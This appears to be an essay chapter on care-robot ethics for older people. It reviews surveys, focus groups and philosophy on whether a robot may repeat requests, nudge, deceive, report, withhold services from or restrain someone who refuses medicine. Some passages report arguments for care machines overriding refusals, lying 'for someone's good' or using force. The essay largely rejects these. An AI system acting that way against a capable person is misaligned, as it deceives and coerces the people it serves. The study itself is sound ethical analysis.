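The most detailed discussions took place in ACCOMPANY, a European project that developed a mobile robot with an arm for older people living alone. Its ethics researchers held 21 focus groups in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The 123 participants were older people, unpaid carers such as relatives, or paid carers. They discussed four invented cases:

- Maria's robot urges her to move about and take her medicine, as her doctors advise. Visiting health professionals can look up whether she did.
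- Frank sees few people. His daughter wants the robot to introduce him to an online forum about fishing, his old hobby, but he resists.
- Nina is rude to her carers, which distresses her daughter. Her robot reacts negatively when she is rude to it.
- Louis often falls, and has spent a long time on the floor, but he won't let the robot alert his family. He also uses it to gamble online, which his family wants to restrict.

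Most participants looked for a way to reach agreement. Older people favoured compromises, such as Frank trying the forum once before rejecting it. Unpaid carers relied on persuasion. Paid carers preferred to negotiate, for example by letting Maria plan her exercise around a favourite television programme. If this failed, older participants tended to think that the older person's wishes should prevail, and unpaid carers accepted that they might have to give in. Paid carers conceded less, and one said that Louis would have to accept alerts or lose support at home.

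Not all of the suggested persuasion was gentle. One participant suggested that Frank's daughter open the forum as if by accident, because changing people's minds sometimes takes foul means as well as fair. Participants were much happier with persuasion by humans than by robots. They doubted that a robot could persuade well and feared that a machine that never tires would wear people down. Some worried that Maria would become dehydrated if the robot tried to make her walk to the kitchen by refusing to fetch her drinks.

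Many participants based what the robot should do on the job they imagined it doing. They thought a robot servant should obey, but a robot nurse shouldn't help Louis gamble, since a human nurse wouldn't suggest a game of poker. They gave the robot different jobs in different situations, and what it should do changed with the job. Assigning the robot a job settles little, because the same robot may both fetch slippers and hand out tablets.

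Others assumed the user had agreed to the robot's rules before it arrived and thought she should keep to them. Many thought whoever paid for the robot could reasonably take it back from a user who wouldn't cooperate. The researchers accept such agreements if the user knows what the robot can do and how she can refuse, and if repeated refusals lead to a conversation about removing it. How she came to agree matters too. One older participant thought Maria should keep to her choice, but only assuming that nobody had told her to take the robot or go into a care home. An unpaid carer wanted users to sign that they were accepting the robot instead of a care home. We could learn from such a signature that the user wants to stay at home, but very little about what she wants the robot to do there.

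Before the focus groups met, the researchers had argued on philosophical grounds that autonomy should come before five other values: safety, privacy, independence, social contact and "enablement", which means helping someone regain abilities. Participants weren't told this, but the groups mostly put autonomy first too, except when there was a risk of serious harm. This gives the ranking some support, though the researchers had written the scenarios to bring these six values into conflict, so participants could be expected to talk about them. The researchers also didn't count how many people held each view, and they warn against generalising.

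### Twelve responses to a refused medicine

Two other researchers put numbers on a case close to Mrs Brandt's. They played the part of robot developers and asked people in the United States about Annie, who doesn't want to take her medicine. A total of 304 people completed the online questionnaire, and the researchers kept the answers of 223 after checks on attention and location. These respondents considered twelve things the robot could do:

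| Telling others | Pressing Annie |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | Accept her decision |
| Record the refusal in a private file for emergencies | Repeat the request |
| Text a trusted person she has chosen | Refuse her other orders until she takes the medicine |
| Text her doctor | Cut off television, radio and internet until she takes it |
| Text a list of people chosen by the doctor | Restrict where she can go until she takes it |
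| Text people who have asked to hear of problems | Restrain her and give the medicine by force |

Respondents first ranked the actions in each column by how badly they violated Annie's privacy or autonomy. Agreement, measured by Kendall's W (0 for none, 1 for identical rankings), was 0.64 for autonomy and only 0.37 for privacy. People apparently share a rough idea of what violates someone's autonomy, but agree much less about what violates their privacy.

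Respondents then said which actions were permissible if skipping the medicine would bring on a particular illness. The eight illnesses ranged from mild vision impairment to acute schizophrenia. Each had a disability weight from earlier research, on a scale where 0 is as good as full health and 1 is as bad as death. In about half of the 96 pairs of action and illness, more than 75 percent of respondents gave the same answer. The researchers extracted five rules:

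1. The robot should always repeat the request.
2. It should never restrain the patient.
3. It should always take some action if the patient has acute schizophrenia.
4. If the condition is severe, it should record the decision and inform the doctor, a trusted person or both.
5. If the condition is less severe, it should never constrain the patient's autonomy.

The researchers also fitted a line to the share of respondents who approved of the actions. If w is the disability weight, the line is

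approval of pressing Annie = 0.324 + 0.132w
approval of telling others = 0.451 + 0.278w.

Approval of pressing her therefore rises from about 32 percent for the mildest illness to 43 percent for the worst, while approval of telling others rises from about 45 to 67 percent. The steeper rise for telling others just missed the usual standard of statistical significance, but it fits the fourth rule.

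We can be less confident in the rules than in the percentages. The researchers wanted rules that nearly everybody accepts, but with 75 percent agreement, one person in four may object. The wording also changed between the questionnaire and the rules. In the questionnaire, Annie would develop schizophrenia or severe depression if she skipped the medicine, so she might be thinking clearly when she refused it. The third and fourth rules refer to patients who already have the condition, some of whom may be unable to make the decision. A developer who copied these rules would apply answers about one group of people to another.

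They also give Mrs Brandt's machine little guidance. It could ask her again, though it's unclear how often "always" means. Whether it should tell her doctor depends on whether heart failure counts as severe, but the researchers included only non-fatal illnesses.

### Force and insistence

Hardly anyone in the Annie survey approved of force, and experiments suggest that people mind it even more from a robot than from a human. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues report four experiments with 2,150 participants, 1,883 of whom are included in the main analyses. Each participant read one version of a story set in 2035, in which a doctor orders a nurse, Lena, to make sure an unwilling patient takes a medicine. Lena is human in some versions and a robot in others. She has reason to think the medicine isn't absolutely necessary, and she either gives it by force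 or disobeys the doctor and leaves the patient alone. Participants rated her conduct on ten items, from 1 to 7.

In the table, effect sizes are partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings that a factor explains once the other factors are set aside. The last column shows how many points lower participants rated a robot than a human when both used force.

| Participants analysed | What else varied | Effect of using force | Extra effect when a robot uses it | Robot's penalty |
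|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 981 | Competent or incompetent nurse | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.58 or 0.68 |
| 267 | Patient lives or dies | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.56 or 0.70 |
| 500 | Human or AI doctor | 0.17 | 0.06 | 1.44 |

The 1.44 is probably not comparable with the other penalties. Its test statistic implies a standard error of about 0.29, twice that expected from 250 people whose ratings varied as much as in the other experiments. The figure may be the sum of the penalties under the human and the AI doctor, which would explain the larger standard error and put the average penalty at about 0.72. The robot's penalty would then be between half a point and one point in every experiment. When Lena left the patient alone, she was generally not rated lower for being a robot.

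Participants had no middle option between force and disobedience, so their ratings reflect both respect for the patient and attitudes to following orders. An incompetent human nurse, for instance, was rated slightly better when she obeyed. The medicine also wasn't strictly necessary, which removes the best reason for using force.

People's judgments follow a different pattern when the carer insists without using force. In 2021, another team gave an adapted version of the story to 524 adults, mostly Brazilian or Portuguese. Lena, again a nurse or a robot, visits a woman who has a physical illness but no cognitive problems and who refuses an unpleasant medicine. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of skipping it. She then either accepts the refusal or tells the woman that she will have to take the medicine.

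| Rating from 1 to 7 | Lena accepts the refusal | Lena insists |
|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warm | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competent | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthy | 5.11 | 5.37 |

Participants found the robot's conduct as acceptable as the human's, whether it accepted the refusal or insisted. Perhaps people object specifically to a machine physically handling someone, though the two teams also used different samples and slightly different questions. The advantage in trust appeared only when Lena had talked about benefits.

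A company could therefore build a different robot depending on what it asks customers. It would build one that gives way if it asked which robot behaved more acceptably, but one that tells Mrs Brandt she has to take her tablet if it asked which seemed more competent.

Laakasuo and colleagues also interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, whose average age was 80, about the version in which the robot uses force. Many reacted with fear or aversion. Some concentrated so hard on the patient's loss of control that they forgot a robot was involved. Residents who needed the most care were slightly less troubled and "supposed they would get used to anything", though this does not mean they approved. When the interviewer asked about a human nurse instead, some thought a human would be worse because she would know what she was doing, while others preferred a human because they could ask her why.

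### A human who can answer

One of the most consistent findings is that people want somebody they can question. In the ACCOMPANY groups, many participants wanted a human go-between to explain things and do the persuading. Two thirds of the Finnish residents blamed the supervising doctor or the robot's programmer for the forced medicine, and many insisted that the robot could not be responsible. The Brazilian and Portuguese participants rated a human Lena's moral responsibility at 4.44 out of 7 and a robot's at 3.30, whichever decision it made.

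Health workers in the Americas also want humans to supervise care robots. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (Londoño, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), 152 people in the United States and 146 in Mexico and Chile watched videos of four kinds of robot, which deliver supplies, help patients into bed, measure vital signs or help people walk. Average overall ratings ranged from 5.5 to 6.6 out of 7. In their comments, participants from all three countries asked for human supervision and wanted it to be clear who is liable if a robot drops somebody. Many also doubted that robots belonged in psychiatric or children's wards, where patients might not understand what the machine was.

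The type of robot explained less than 2 percent of the variation in ratings. Differences between countries were also small, except that Americans were more willing to use such robots personally. Participants in Mexico and Chile often understood fairness as a question of who could afford a robot, while Americans worried more about biased data.

These high ratings don't show public support for robots that override people. The written introductions mentioned benefits such as a lighter workload, and none of the four tasks involved a patient who says no. Londoño and colleagues recruited people with experience in or links to the health sector and didn't ask patients whether they would want such a machine to lift them.

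### When someone falls

Fewer people agree that a robot should respect a refusal when the person may have fallen. In every ACCOMPANY group, the prevailing view was that Louis's robot should call for help after a fall even if he had told it not to. Participants would first give him time to get up, and one Dutch carer suggested an alarm after ten minutes in the same spot. Louis could adjust the delay within narrow limits and choose who received the alert, but he couldn't switch it off. Participants didn't agree on how long the robot should wait.

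Some very old people reject even this compromise. *Misalignments of values and preferences* (Tian, Wangmo and Savulescu, 2025) reports interviews with 27 older people and 23 professional carers in Switzerland about buttons, wearables, sensors and cameras. Among the older people, the women were 90 on average and the men 84. One woman in her nineties who lived alone accepted that she might suddenly fall, and was content to have reached her age. But a man who had fallen onto a bedside table, and whose wife had called for help, said he would have needed an alarm button if he had been alone.

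The carers were just as divided. One was troubled that an injured resident might wait three or four hours for help. Others asked why anyone would monitor a person who was ready to die, or complained about residents who rang every five minutes. So a designer can't predict people's views of alarms from whether they give or receive care.

Overriding people's wishes can also fail in practice. One carer described a mat beside the bed that sounds an alarm when a resident gets up. Residents who dislike it climb out over the foot of the bed instead, which presumably makes them more likely to fall than stepping on the mat would.

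Tian and colleagues recommend matching carers with older people who share their outlook, within limits that guarantee everyone adequate care. This might spare both sides a lot of irritation, but few short-staffed services can choose who visits whom. It is easier to adjust an alarm than to replace a nurse, but the nurse who has to answer the alarm may think it goes off too often or too late.

### Who gets to know

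People disagree more about whether a refusal should be reported than about whether a person may refuse. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, interviewed 23 people at a Swiss nursing home (five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders) about a planned robot that would fetch residents for therapy. All groups agreed that a resident may refuse to go, but all except the residents wanted the robot to encourage her first. One relative said it "should motivate but not decide". If a resident refused, therapists wanted to hear about it so that they could step in.

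One resident expected that "if I tell the robot something, it will remain confidential". Caregivers generally agreed, but made an exception for information about her physical and mental condition, which may be what she would want to confide. Zhong and Schmiedel recommend that the robot ask for her consent before it passes on health information, but that it notify staff when she refuses therapy or walks back alone, whether or not she consents. A therapist needs to know that the resident will miss a session, but not the reason, unless the resident wants to share it.

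Some residents wanted to walk back without the robot, and one of them didn't want to burden it. A caregiver replied that some residents can't judge the danger and that safety comes first. That is a good reason to assess those residents, but not to escort everyone.

The study included only five residents from a single home, so it can reveal disagreements but can't measure how common they are. A staff member also sat in on the residents' group discussion, which may have made it harder for them to complain about staff.

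The ACCOMPANY groups mostly accepted that health professionals could see the robot's records, but worried about relatives seeing them. One older participant would have told Louis's daughters-in-law about falls he couldn't get up from, but nothing more personal. On this view, Mrs Brandt's machine might tell her nurse about the skipped tablet, but not her daughter. That would suit many people, but not someone who confides most in her daughter and has a different nurse every week.

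Professionals also disagree with each other. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a study by Kim and colleagues in which caregivers and medical staff reached similar decisions about an older person who ignored reminders to take medicine, but disagreed about a camera that detects falls in the bathroom. Medical staff gave more weight to the person's dignity and her request to stop filming, while caregivers thought they needed to watch to do their job. The designers responded with software that analyses the movement of joints without storing the camera's images. This is better than putting the camera to a vote because it gives each side part of what it wanted, but it still leaves a camera in the bathroom of someone who may have asked for it to stop.

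### Who owns the robot

Opinion also depends on who owns the machine. For Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015), the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank, analysed 325 responses to an online poll. In one case, Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who can't fetch things herself, orders her robot to bring her a drink, although her doctor has told her to stop drinking. In another, Jack, who is severely obese and has had a stroke, asks for junk food. More than three quarters of respondents said the robot should obey at least sometimes if the patient owned it, but fewer than half said so if somebody else owned it.

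Respondents split evenly when asked directly whether ownership should matter. Robohub contrasts this with the earlier answers, but the two results are compatible, because the drop from over three quarters to under half could come entirely from the half who said ownership should matter.

It is harder to see why ownership should matter so much. The risk to Emma's liver and her wish for a drink are the same whoever bought the robot. If ownership decides, a woman who relies on a public scheme is refused the wine she could have if she could afford her own robot. Washington's Medicaid programme and the Korean councils that hand out dolls would gain a say over their clients' habits that no shop has over its customers. A health service may reasonably decline to pay for a robot that delivers alcohol, as long as it says so beforehand, but its right to decide how it spends its money gives it no general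 authority over Emma.

Several respondents wanted a compromise. One proposed a robot that refuses once or twice, with some caring words, and then obeys. This resembles what the ACCOMPANY groups wanted from human carers. However, anyone could answer the poll, so it doesn't show how many people outside a robotics website would agree.

### What opinion can justify

The researchers who asked about Annie argue for choosing a robot's rules by survey. Each answer costs less than a dollar, and a large sample takes less than a day. Respondents judge specific actions that a programmer can implement, and anybody can inspect the resulting rules. They also argue that the method is legitimate, because they think the limits of acceptable conduct, for humans and robots alike, depend on what the social group accepts.

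The practical advantages are real, but the claim to legitimacy is weaker. Democratic decisions normally involve public argument, a vote open to the people affected and a chance to reverse the result, and an online questionnaire provides none of these. A group's acceptance also can't be what makes every rule right. If it were, a town could make it right to hold Mrs Brandt down and medicate her by approving of it, and anyone who protested would be wrong by definition.

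Some smaller matters do depend largely on local convention, such as whether it is rude for a robot to knock and then enter. Even so, one resident in the Swiss nursing home was happy for the robot to knock and come in, while another wanted it to wait for permission. The robot can ask each resident which they prefer.

A majority view might still be good evidence of what is right, even if it doesn't make anything right. The Marquis de Condorcet gave the classic argument for this in the eighteenth century. Suppose 223 people judge independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being correct. The majority will then be correct more than 99 percent of the time. But if each has only a 40 percent chance, the majority will be wrong just as often. The argument therefore depends on respondents being more likely to be right than wrong, and if they aren't, a larger sample won't correct the error and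 can make a wrong majority more likely.

The people in these studies may not be good judges of Mrs Brandt's life. Half of those who judged Annie's robot were 34 or younger, and only 11.5 percent of the Brazilian and Portuguese sample had ever needed care. The Finnish and Swiss interviews and the ACCOMPANY groups included many old people, but none of these projects set out to recruit people with dementia. Even a 90-year-old who is content to risk a fall is not qualified to judge what a neighbour of the same age should risk.

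Stories also leave out most of what care is like. Someone who approves of a second reminder on a screen doesn't hear it every morning for three years, and someone who wants Louis left in peace doesn't have to lift him. One Finnish resident objected to the forced medicine partly because it wasn't necessary, so changing one sentence of the story might have changed her answer. The Annie researchers note that people often fear imagined robots and feel better about real ones. The ACCOMPANY researchers suggest letting a person live with the robot for a trial period and then for a while without it. What that person says afterwards would be much better evidence about their own machine than a stranger's opinion of Annie's.

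Other people's opinions are still useful to designers. Focus groups can uncover harms that an engineer would miss, such as a woman going thirsty because her robot won't fetch her a drink. Surveys can inform default settings, and people who share the burden of care should be heard. Louis's daughters-in-law, for example, have a say in how often they drive over at night. This doesn't entitle them to stop him gambling away their inheritance, and the ACCOMPANY participants agreed.

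The ACCOMPANY researchers treated their participants' views as evidence but did not always follow them. The groups persuaded the researchers that safety might matter more than they had thought. But some paid carers liked the idea that a robot's records would stop patients from cheating about their treatment, and the researchers disagreed. They argued that other adults can mislead their doctors about what they take, so health professionals should need an older person's consent before they check her account against her robot's records.

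## When may a care machine press, report or overrule a person?

The ACCOMPANY researchers thought an older person should be as free as anyone else to mislead her doctor. This opinion rests on a general argument about age, which two members of the project, Sorell and Draper (2014), set out in full in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*. They argue that a care robot should normally put a person's autonomy ahead of her safety, as long as she can make her own decisions. People who can't make the decision at hand need other protections.

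### The freedoms of a younger adult

The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Younger adults may run their own lives, take risks and make mistakes, even if their families disapprove.
2. Treating older adults differently needs a moral reason, which would have to be something about age that makes people less able to run their lives.
3. Frailty and ordinary forgetfulness are not such reasons. Many younger people are immobile or forgetful, and nobody concludes that they can't decide for themselves.
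4. Isolation and physical decline can stop older people from using their freedom, but technology can compensate for both.
5. So a care robot should give older people the freedom that younger adults have.

Sorell and Draper distinguish autonomy from independence, which means carrying out one's choices without other people's permission, help or money. A man who decides to become a sailor is autonomous, but he isn't independent if he needs a shipping company to hire him. Mrs Brandt is in the same position when she needs a lift to choir practice.

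Sorell and Draper apply the argument to everyday risks. If an older person would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame, she should be able to switch off the robot's reminders to use it. She should usually decide for herself what counts as an emergency, so a sensor that detects an untaken tablet should alert her, not a remote carer. If a bath overflows, the robot may turn off the water, which is easy to undo, and then ask her what to do. They admit that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, but they want a high threshold for intervening because a cautious safety regime could leave an older person with no freedom.

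The argument doesn't show how much freedom younger adults should have, so someone who wants machines to nag people of every age could accept it. But it does give us a useful test, which is whether we would accept the same machine for a 45-year-old with the same illness. Few people, for example, would want a machine that told a 45-year-old's mother about a skipped tablet.

It also seems to prove more than Sorell and Draper want. A 45-year-old may refuse chemotherapy, so equal freedom should include the freedom to risk one's life. Yet they let autonomy give way when respecting it would threaten a person's life. Another case they discuss suggests a solution. If someone asks a robot to drop her from a high balcony, they think it should refuse even if she has decided this competently, because it normally couldn't tell whether she had. That reason concerns what the robot can know, not whether safety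 matters more than autonomy. If it is the right reason, the machine must take more care to check that a decision is really the person's own when her life is at risk. It would still respect a refusal she had already talked through with her nurse.

A robot that dropped her would also be killing her itself, whereas one that accepts a person's refusal of a tablet lets the illness take its course. *Designing robots that do no harm* (Hutler, Rieder and colleagues, 2023) makes this distinction between causing harm and allowing it, and treats "do no harm" as a minimum standard for robots in healthcare.

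### Eight responses to a refusal

When Mrs Brandt refuses her tablet, the machine has eight main options. The table lists them roughly from least to most intrusive, for the case where only she is at risk.

| Response | Example | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | Leave the tablet in the drawer | Her refusal |
| Repeat | Ask again in an hour | A fair chance that she was busy or forgot |
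| Persuade | Tell her about a later dose | Relevant facts she may not have considered |
| Nudge | Put the tablet beside her breakfast | An open, easily ignored prompt that she wouldn't resent |
| Deceive | Say that the nurse is on her way to check | Her earlier agreement to this kind of pretence |
| Report | Message the nurse | Her agreement, or a sign that she can't respond |
| Withhold a service | Refuse to switch on the radio | Her own earlier request for such an incentive |
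| Restrain | Block the door until she takes it | Nothing |

The order is only rough. Many people would rather a machine told the nurse about a skipped tablet than lied to them, and two weeks of reminders may be more intrusive than one message to the nurse.

Five considerations help in choosing whether to press, report or overrule a person who refuses care: how severe the harm would be, how probable it is, whether anyone could reverse it, whether the refusal is voluntary, and what the person agreed to earlier. A refusal is voluntary if the person knows what she is refusing and nobody has pressured her. If she is a capable adult, the first three considerations should mainly determine how carefully the machine checks that her refusal is voluntary. They don't give the machine authority to overrule her once it has confirmed that it is.

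A second request is easy to justify because it catches mistakes with little bother. Suppose 30 of every 100 refusals happen because the person is busy or half asleep, and asking an hour later corrects 27 of them. Of the 73 remaining refusals, only 3 are mistakes, or about 4 percent. A third request would therefore bother 70 people who meant what they said in order to reach 3 who didn't. That may be worthwhile for insulin, but hardly for a single water tablet.

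A care machine should try to persuade someone only when it has something new to say, such as that Mrs Brandt could take the tablet after rehearsal. If she already knows this and still refuses, repeating it every Thursday can only work by wearing her down. A severe risk justifies a longer and blunter conversation, but she should still be able to end it.

Once a care machine reports something about a person to a nurse, she can't take it back. Sorell and Draper think that care robots should not normally be able to pass on information about their users without permission, but that a robot may sometimes have to report a fall against the person's wishes. The case for reporting a fall is clearest when she doesn't answer the robot, since silence isn't a refusal. It is much weaker if she sits up and says she is fine.

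A care machine can withhold a service for different reasons. If it declines to carry a pan of boiling oil, it is avoiding a danger in the task itself. If it leaves a user to butter her own toast, it may be helping her stay independent, and Sorell and Draper don't think this necessarily works against her autonomy. But switching off her radio until she takes her heart tablet is a threat, because the radio has nothing to do with her heart. Such threats work best on the people who depend most on the machine.

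Johnston (2022), in *Ethical Design and Use of Robotic Care of the Elderly*, describes a robot that restrains an older person from climbing on a chair to reach a cupboard. The robot prevents a fall but compromises her dignity and overrides her choice. Often the machine could do better by fetching the item or steadying the chair. If she insists on climbing, the robot has good reason to warn her clearly because a broken hip is serious, but that risk doesn't justify restraining her, since a 45-year-old with brittle bones is also allowed to climb on a chair.

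John Stuart Mill described an exception in *On Liberty* (1859). If a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, someone may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. A machine could likewise catch Mrs Brandt's arm as she steps towards a stair she doesn't know is broken, but it would have to let go once she knew.

### Nudges

A nudge changes how a choice is presented to people without removing any option or making one much harder or more expensive to choose. Putting the tablet next to Mrs Brandt's cup is a nudge, and so is scheduling reminders for when she is most agreeable.

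Defenders of nudging argue that a woman's heart tablet has to be put somewhere, and if every arrangement influences her, the machine may as well choose the one that is good for her heart. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a machine without influence, but it doesn't show that the machine should choose the arrangement. It could ask her where she wants the tablet. If she says "in the drawer, on Thursdays", moving it next to her cup would get round her decision.

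They also argue that nudges help people do what they already want to do. This is true of someone who keeps forgetting a tablet she means to take, but not of Mrs Brandt on choir days, so a nudge that helps her on Tuesday works against her on Thursday. One way to check is to tell her about the nudge. If it works only when she doesn't notice it, or if she would be annoyed to learn of it, the machine is probably steering her when it should be helping.

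The robot in the ACCOMPANY project shows a face on a tablet that can look worried about its user, or displeased when she is impatient. Its designers hope this will help people who see few others keep their social skills. Sorell and Draper think the face might do some good even if the older person doesn't much like it, as long as the designers have consulted older people as a group. This conflicts with their own argument. We don't give rude 45-year-olds a machine to improve their manners, so an older person should at least be able to switch the face off.

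### Lying for someone's own good

Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, reviews the arguments about deception by humanlike robots. Supporters argue that people trust a robot that seems human, so they are more willing to accept care from it, and that constantly exposing it as a machine would spoil this effect. Some consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, therefore accept deception if the designers mean well and the person is better off.

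Tamir discusses opponents of deception, including Robert and Linda Sparrow, who argue that illusions don't serve people's real interests and that deceiving people treats them as objects to manage. Deception also undermines consent, because a person needs true information to decide whether she wants a robot to look after her.

Tamir proposes a compromise, "minimally-necessary deception", which permits deception only as far as the care recipient's wellbeing requires it. For a capable person, this wrongly gives the decision to the machine. Mrs Brandt's wellbeing includes both her heart and her singing, and people disagree about how to balance them. If a machine may lie to her whenever her wellbeing requires it, the machine decides how to balance them without telling her.

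The subject of the lie also matters. If the machine calls the water tablet a vitamin, she makes a medical decision based on a false belief. If Hyodol's doll greets her by saying it has waited all day, and she knows it is a doll, she may have no false belief. People enjoy novels and puppets in the same way. The greeting becomes deceptive if she believes the doll suffers when she goes out, and worse if that belief leads her to miss rehearsals.

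A person can agree to some deception. Patients join drug trials knowing that they may receive a placebo, and they don't need to know which pill they got. But Tamir argues that a person may need considerable competence to see through a robot's human appearance and consent to it freely, and that seeing through it could destroy the trust the appearance was meant to create. This is a bigger problem for a robot that only works if people mistake it for a human than for one that people like despite knowing what it is.

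A care machine that lies also gives people reason to doubt its later warnings, which is a practical objection that doesn't depend on any theory. Suppose the machine tells Mrs Brandt that the nurse is coming, and nobody comes. The next time it warns her about something serious, she has a good reason to ignore it. A company that programs the lie into ten thousand machines gives all its customers the same reason to ignore warnings, whereas a human carer who tells one white lie puts one relationship at risk.

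### Agreeing to pressure in advance

Pressure is easier to defend if the person has requested it. Physiotherapists coax, persuade and sometimes bully patients into repeating uncomfortable movements, and many patients are grateful later. Sorell and Draper suggest that whether a robot may do the same could depend on what its user agreed to when it arrived in her home.

Suppose Mrs Brandt has a hip operation and tells the machine on Monday: "Remind me about my exercises three times a day, and don't give up the first time I tell you to go away." On Wednesday she is tired and tells it to go away. The machine may ask again, because she foresaw this reluctance. But if she says she has thought it over and no longer wants to do the exercises, she has ended the agreement.

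An agreement is useful even if she can end it at any time. It allows the machine to do things that would otherwise be rude, such as ignoring the first "no", and it lets her decide how hard the agreement should be to end. She could require a cancellation to take effect only the next morning, so that one bad evening doesn't undo her plan. A one-night delay does her little harm if the machine only uses words to press her. The delay would be unacceptable if the machine held her by the arm, because being held all night is a serious harm in itself.

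An earlier agreement would not authorise pressure in these cases:

- The circumstances have changed, for instance because the exercises now cause a sharp pain.
- The machine uses the agreement for another purpose, such as getting her to take her tablets.
- She didn't know what the pressure would be like. Three reminders a day may sound harmless until she has lived with them for a month.
- Someone else made the agreement for her, or left her no real choice.

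Johnston worries that relatives may push an older person to accept a robot because it saves the relatives work, and that the technology is hard to explain. She concludes that informed consent "appears illusory". That is too strong as a general claim, since families also press people to have operations, and doctors can still obtain real consent by talking to the patient alone. Her concerns do suggest that someone without a stake in the answer should ask Mrs Brandt about the settings while her daughter is out of the room, and ask again after a few weeks.

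Taking the machine away is another way to pressure someone. Sorell and Draper see no objection to removing a publicly funded exercise device that nobody uses. But if the machine also fetches things and calls for help, removing it because its owner skips her exercises would deprive her of those functions too.

### An infection that can spread

So far only Mrs Brandt has been at risk. Two cases show what changes when other people are at risk too. Suppose she has tuberculosis of the spine, which could paralyse or kill her but which she can't pass on by coughing or singing. She understands this and stops taking her tablets because they make her sick. Now suppose the tuberculosis is in her lungs and she can infect others. The tablets, side effects and danger to her are the same. She stops treatment for the same reason and keeps going to choir practice.

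In the spinal case, the machine should make sure she understands the danger and offer to arrange a conversation about the side effects. If she still refuses, it should accept her decision. In the lung case, the other singers breathe the same air and have not agreed to the risk. She cannot accept it on their behalf, so her refusal does not settle whether the machine may tell anyone.

Considerations about harm now carry more weight, but they also limit what the machine may do. One missed dose barely changes the risk to the choir, while three missed weeks may change it a lot, so the machine needn't report the first refusal. If she stays at home and sees nobody, she endangers no one. The machine should tell her before it makes a report, so that she can ring the clinic herself. It should report to the clinic that treats her, which can act on the information, rather than to the whole choir.

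Even here, the machine shouldn't lock her in. Where the law allows officials to isolate an infectious person, they have to give reasons, and the person can usually challenge the decision. She would have no comparable way to challenge the machine, and it might be wrong about whether she is still infectious.

Patients who fear being reported may hide their tablets instead of refusing them openly. This is a good reason to keep the reporting rule narrow and explain it on the first day, because people who know that the machine reports only a serious danger to others have less reason to hide anything else.

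### Carers, visitors and insults

Carers rarely face a case as clear as an infection. Sorell and Draper consider the objection that their framework accounts for the ways carers threaten an older person's autonomy but not for the hard work carers do. According to this objection, as the person depends more on others, her freedom to take risks should shrink and her carers should receive more reports. Sorell and Draper reply that the robots they have in mind are for people with only moderate disabilities, so the conflict that high dependence would create doesn't arise. They accept that what carers may know or veto is a difficult question, but put the burden of proof on the carers.

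The reply is incomplete, because even a moderately disabled person can exhaust her daughter. Like Louis's daughters-in-law, Mrs Brandt's daughter has a say in how often she drives over at night, and the machine should stop calling her at night if she asks. But she may not have it keep her mother in bed so that no calls are needed. Similarly, a nurse can refuse to lift someone without a hoist because of the risk of a back injury, but that doesn't entitle the nurse to decide when the person gets up.

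Visitors also have a claim to privacy. Johnston notes that a robot monitoring an older person's home may also record the movements of her guests. Mrs Brandt's consent to a camera doesn't cover a friend who comes to tell her about a divorce. The machine could announce that it is recording or switch the camera off until the friend leaves.

Mrs Brandt might also ask the machine to hurt someone, for example by tripping a salesman who won't leave. Hutler and colleagues propose that people who work with a robot must have good reason to believe that it won't violate their own moral or legal obligations, because nobody may escape a duty by having a machine break it. Mrs Brandt may not trip the salesman herself, so she may not have the machine do it. For the same reason, a nurse who may not hold down a capable patient may not have a robot do so.

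The principle applies less strictly to insults. Hutler and colleagues say that it may not apply where a robot can't cause significant harm, such as when a robot vacuum cleaner bumps into somebody's toe. If Mrs Brandt wants to tell her brother-in-law that he is a bore, the machine can pass on the message as hers, as a telephone would. It shouldn't make up more insults for her, and it should decline to shout racist abuse at her nurse, because the nurse can't hang up and has to come back tomorrow.

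### Limits that no setting can change

Perhaps some constraints should be fixed, so that Mrs Brandt's value profile can't change them. The objection is that each would assume one side of some moral dispute is right, and four candidates are worth testing against it.

**A care machine should not use force against a capable person who is refusing.** Someone who believes in a duty to preserve life may think a little force is right when the alternative is death. The limit can also restrict autonomy as well as protect it. For example, it prevents the machine from holding a woman back from the drinks cabinet even if she wants it to, though she can ask a friend to keep the key. The best defence of the limit is that a machine may misread a refusal and that an injury to a frail person may be permanent. Somebody who thinks force is sometimes right can still doubt that this machine should decide when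 to use it.

**The machine must not make false statements about her medicines, her risks or who receives her data.** It doesn't have to volunteer everything. Some people would rather not hear bad news, so she can tell it not to mention her prognosis, and it can answer a question with "You asked me not to discuss that". The limit does deny comforting falsehoods to people who want them, including in families where a kind lie is a mark of love. This is defensible because they can't know in advance which falsehood will affect a decision they care about.

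**The machine must not withhold water, food, warmth or emergency calls to make her comply.** Few moral outlooks approve of making an old woman thirsty for her own good, and the method is dangerous, even if mild deprivation works, as a believer in firm incentives could argue. The limit needn't cover television, because she may want to set herself a rule of no quiz show until she has done her exercises.

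**A care machine should not deliberately injure anyone.** Hutler and colleagues start from "do no harm" because they consider it uncontroversial. Yet many people believe in self-defence and might want the machine to trip a burglar. Here too the main problem is the machine's mistakes, because it may take a grandson in the hall at night for a burglar. Calling the police and switching on the lights achieves most of what the person in its care wants, without the risk of breaking the grandson's leg.

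A ban on reporting without consent should be a default, with narrow exceptions that the person receiving care knows about. If it were fixed in the same way, the machine couldn't warn the clinic about an infection, or call for help for someone who is unconscious and never filled in the form.

### What the EU AI Act forbids

Two bans in the EU's AI Act apply to care machines. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) prohibits those that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The European Union left both bans unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the wording in force.

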